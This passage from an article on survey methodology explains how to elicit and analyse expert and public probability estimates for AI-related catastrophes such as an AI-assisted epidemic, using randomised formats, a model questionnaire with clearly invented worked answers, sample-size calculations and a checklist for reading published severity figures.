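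Researchers who show example probabilities should spread them evenly from common to rare. In Persoskie and Downs's experiments, comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed other estimates relatively little. But any example can anchor respondents' answers. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have influenced the experts. They accepted that different experts would then imagine different policies.

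### Randomising what nobody can settle

When researchers can't tell which of two wordings is better, they can give each to a random half of the sample. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI does this for its questions about timing. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

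For high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the fixed-years group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. This is a reasonable compromise, but if one format is accurate, combining it with the other makes the forecast wrong.

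Keeping both formats made the comparison over time much more reliable. If the team had used only fixed years in 2022 and only fixed probabilities in 2023, the switch alone could have brought the forecast forward by about 17 years, more than the actual change of 13 years. With both formats, they could show that even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

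A severity survey can ask for probabilities or quantiles, a choice that Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Half of the respondents could estimate the chance of at least one million deaths, and the other half could estimate the death toll that has a 5% chance of being exceeded.

Randomly assigned versions of a question are most informative when they differ in only one respect. Forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every *occupation* by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain this gap of about 70 years, because the two questions also had different assumptions and came after different questions. Randomising also has drawbacks, since only part of the sample answers each version and researchers have two results to explain in the report.

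### A model questionnaire

The expert version starts with a definition:

> An AI-assisted epidemic is an outbreak of a disease that someone made or altered with help from an AI system, and probably could not have without it. It must begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. Count deaths from the disease anywhere in the world within two years of the first case. If there are several, consider only the deadliest epidemic.

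1. What is the chance that an AI-assisted epidemic kills at least 100 people? Give a percentage. If it is below 1%, also give it as a number in 100,000. You may use decimals.
2. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic has killed at least 100 people. What is the chance that it kills at least 10,000? One million? 100 million? One billion? Everyone?
3. Under the same assumption, what is the chance that it reduces the world's economic output over those two years by at least $10 billion? $1 trillion? $10 trillion?
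4. Under the same assumption, what is the chance that a country of more than 10 million people postpones a national election by at least a year because of it?
5. What most influenced your answers?

A random half of the experts first see the chances that a fair coin lands heads 3, 7, 10, 13 and 17 times in a row: 12.5%, 0.8%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0008%. The other half see no examples. Coin flips provide examples spread fairly evenly across the range of probabilities, without likening an epidemic to a lottery win or a freak accident.

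The public version is shorter and allows "don't know" throughout:

1. Some people worry that someone could use AI to help make a new disease. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this happens by the end of 2031 and the disease kills at least 100 people? (Anyone who answers 0% then sees: "Do you mean that it is impossible, or very unlikely?")
2. Imagine that it did happen. Would the disease kill more than 10,000 people worldwide? (Those who answer yes see the same question for one million, and then for 100 million. A random half start at 100 million and work down.)
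3. Should the government make companies check orders for DNA, if this costs the average taxpayer $2 a year?

### Invented answers, analysed to the end

All the answers in this example are invented. Five experts answered the questions about deaths as follows.

| Expert | Chance of at least 100 deaths | If so, at least 10,000 | At least 1 million | At least 100 million | At least 1 billion | Everyone |
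|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.5% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| E | 20% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

The calculation is the one for exceedance curves, with an extra step for the chance that the epidemic happens at all. To find A's minimum, assume that every epidemic stops at the bottom of its range:

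0.7 × 100 + 0.25 × 10,000 + 0.045 × 1 million + 0.004 × 100 million + 0.001 × 1 billion ≈ 1.45 million deaths

Multiplying by the 2% chance of an epidemic gives about 29,000 expected deaths. For the maximum, each epidemic reaches the top of its range.

| Expert | Overall chance of at least 1 million deaths | Minimum expected deaths | Maximum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 29,000 | 335,000 |
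| B | 2% | 738,000 | 7.3 million |
| C | 0.01% | 600 | 15,000 |
| D | 0.5% | 145,000 | 1.7 million |
| E | 6% | 8.8 million | 66 million |

E's minimum is almost 15,000 times C's, but the experts disagree much less about whether screening is worth its cost. It is worth it by the answers of A, B, D and E, because even their minimums are above 10,000 deaths. C's range includes 10,000, so C's answers don't determine whether it is. The median of the five minimums is 145,000 and the mean is about 2 million. Both are above 10,000, so the choice of average doesn't affect the decision.

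However, A's support depends on very small percentages. If A's answers of 0.5% and 0.1% were really zero, A's minimum would fall to about 1,050 deaths. The minimums for B, D and E would stay above 10,000 even if the researchers rounded all their severity answers down to whole percentages. Before advising the government, the researchers could ask only A and C more detailed questions.

Suppose the experts' other answers give a median overall chance of 1.25% for at least $1 trillion in lost output and 0.25% for a postponed election. The researchers should report these alongside the 0.5% for at least one million deaths, but not add them up, because a single epidemic could cause all three outcomes.

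The public version went to 1,000 invented people. Of the 180 who answered 0% to the first question, 110 said they meant "very unlikely", so only 70 thought an AI-assisted epidemic impossible. On the second question, 850 people gave an opinion, half in each group. In the group that started at 10,000 deaths, 46% expected more than one million, compared with 60% in the group that started at 100 million. The gap is about four times its standard error, so the starting number clearly influenced the answers, and the result is best reported as a range from 46% to 60%. Support for screening was 64% in one group and 66% in the other, a difference well within sampling error. The government can therefore rely more on these people's views about screening than on their estimates of deaths.

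### Finding misunderstandings

The cheapest test is the think-aloud interview, which both the 2023 survey team and the Delphi team used. If a misunderstanding affects one person in four, six interviews, the number in the Delphi pilot, have an 82% chance of including someone who has it (1 − 0.75⁶). The chance falls to 26% if it affects one person in twenty.

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress shows what can go wrong without enough testing. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each option, but the Forecasting Research Institute first misreported the answers as probabilities. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how much the two can differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The panellist's best answer to the question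 as written is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

The question ran to three and a half pages and did not remind panellists at the end what they were being asked. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, admitted to misreading it. The institute had a good reason for the wording, because it can check a forecast of the panel's vote but may never be able to settle whether progress was "rapid". titotal suggests also asking for the panellist's own probability. In an interview, a researcher could also have asked people to restate the question in their own words.

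Consistency checks catch other mistakes, such as rating extinction as more likely than at least a million deaths, or an event as less likely within 20 years than within 10. In the 2023 survey, 196 people, or 7% of the sample, gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, although all of them had published AI research. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Researchers who ask people to reconsider should still keep the original answers, since a high error rate suggests that the question is confusing. The check also catches more mistakes if the two questions are on different pages, where respondents can't simply adjust one answer to fit the other.

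Asking the same people the same question two weeks later measures how stable their answers are. If a typical answer changes by a factor of ten, a threefold difference between two experts means very little. The Delphi study's three rounds don't provide this test, because Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, and the experts had seen other people's reasoning.

Unlike these checks, a split-sample experiment can show whether the scale itself shifts the answers. The versions of the survey differ in one feature, such as the examples, the number of levels or the order of the thresholds. Researchers who want to change both the format and the examples need to test all four combinations, as in the two-by-two experiment on small probabilities.

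### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the coin examples shift the median answer by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2. They plan to compare the average logarithms of the answers in two equal groups. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the shift to detect, 0.5 orders of magnitude, and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers, also in orders of magnitude. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *σ* is 2, *n* is about 252, but it would be 63 with a *σ* of 1 and about 566 with a *σ* of 3. A small pilot can estimate *σ* before the researchers choose a sample size.

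Some people will also drop out or skip the question. If 95% finish and 96% of those answer, as in the 2023 survey, each group has to start with 277 people, or 554 in total. At that survey's response rate of 15%, the researchers would have to invite about 3,700 experts.

The formula assumes that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. A test that compares only the ranks of the answers doesn't need this assumption and can include zeros. If the assumption holds, the rank test requires only about 5% more people. The researchers should choose the test before they see the data.

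### Testing formats on events that can happen

To test which of two response formats is more accurate, researchers need to ask about events whose outcomes they will learn. They could ask about 500 unlikely events over the coming year, such as a particular city breaking its temperature record in a particular month, and randomly assign half the respondents to answer in percentages and the other half to answer with a number in 100,000.

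Suppose the average answer is 1% in the percentage format and 0.1% in the frequency format. The percentage answers imply that about 5 of the 500 events will happen, and the frequency answers imply about 0.5. If four happen, the percentage answers were closer. If the frequency answers were right and the events were independent, the chance of four or more happening would be only about 0.2%. The list should also include some likely events, because a test of only rare events would favor any format that lowers every answer.

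The method soon becomes impractical for smaller probabilities. Distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance equally well would take about 50,000 events. Karger's alternative avoids this problem by using events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. But people may judge those frequencies by remembering news reports, and they have no such memories of human extinction. A format that corrects exaggerated fears of lightning could produce answers that are far too low for a real, new danger.

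Accuracy on near-term forecasts has so far been a poor guide to who is right about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, despite their very different estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecasts were mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Three quarters of that group gave high-level machine intelligence more than a 10% chance of leading to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to take their benchmark forecasts seriously, but someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible could have made the same forecasts.

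Events over a longer period may be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who do well on questions that resolve by 2030 hold different views about long-term risks. Even a clear pattern would be only indirect evidence about extinction.

### Length, comparability and precision

One objection is that longer surveys lose respondents. The expert questionnaire above asks for ten numbers about a single outcome, so covering all 24 risks in the Delphi study would take 240 answers. Saeri and colleagues decided against dividing their risks more finely because they thought the experts could not sustain the extra work.

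The 2023 survey dealt with this by sending most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. According to AI Impacts, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if those who left or skipped the extinction questions were the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. With the same approach, each expert could answer the model questionnaire for three of the 24 risks, but getting 100 answers per risk would take 800 experts.

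Completion rates leave out people who never start a survey, such as Dietterich. Offering payment persuades some of them to respond. The 2023 team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered payment to everyone. Paying thousands of experts to take a long survey could be very expensive.

Improving a question's wording also means that its answers can't be compared directly with those from earlier surveys. When Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience the 2023 survey's extinction question, they changed both its format and its assumptions. Giving a random half of the audience the original question would have shown how much these changes affected the answers, though 89 people is a small sample to split.

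The Expert Survey on Progress in AI keeps its old questions when it adds new versions. In 2023, some respondents saw the earlier definition of AI safety research and others saw one with an extra example about bias. The answers hardly differed, so Grace and colleagues combined them, and future surveys could probably drop the old version. Keeping old questions can also preserve mistakes. The fixed-years question on high-level machine intelligence asks about 40 years, while the others ask about 50, because the team kept an error from an earlier survey for consistency.

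The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Some philosophers have denied that one-off events have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reply that people can learn to forecast unique geopolitical events more accurately, which suggests that such numbers carry some information. But forecasters can't get the feedback on extinction that they get on geopolitical events.

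Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting detailed answers and publishing rounded ones. In the invented example, "from under 15,000 expected deaths to tens of millions" describes the experts' views far better than "a median minimum of 144,653". They should also release the individual answers, because the summary depends on choices that others may want to change. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that even the 2023 survey's timing forecasts required judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves.

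### Checklist for reading a published severity figure

- **Quantity:** Check whether people gave a severity, a probability, a mixture of the two, or a level of concern.
- **Threshold:** Find out where the worst category begins. "Catastrophic" may mean a million deaths or 800 million, and money or political harm may count as well.
- **Conditions:** Look for a deadline and for anything respondents had to assume, such as rapid AI progress or no new safety measures.
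- **Options:** Count the categories and work out the equal share. A result near 20% on a five-level scale could be a sincere estimate or a sign that people didn't know.
- **Format:** For probabilities below 1%, see whether respondents could enter such small numbers and which examples they saw.
- **Respondents:** Use the number of people who answered this question, which may be far smaller than the number who took the survey.
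- **Summary:** Look for both the mean and the median. If they are far apart, a few high answers may be responsible.
- **Other versions:** See whether a random group answered a different wording. If its result was twice as high, treat the published figure as uncertain by at least that much.
- **Comparisons:** Before accepting a trend or a gap between two groups, check that everyone answered the same question in the same format.
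- **Use:** Ask whether the decision would change if the figure were ten times higher or lower. If it wouldn't, the exact number matters little.
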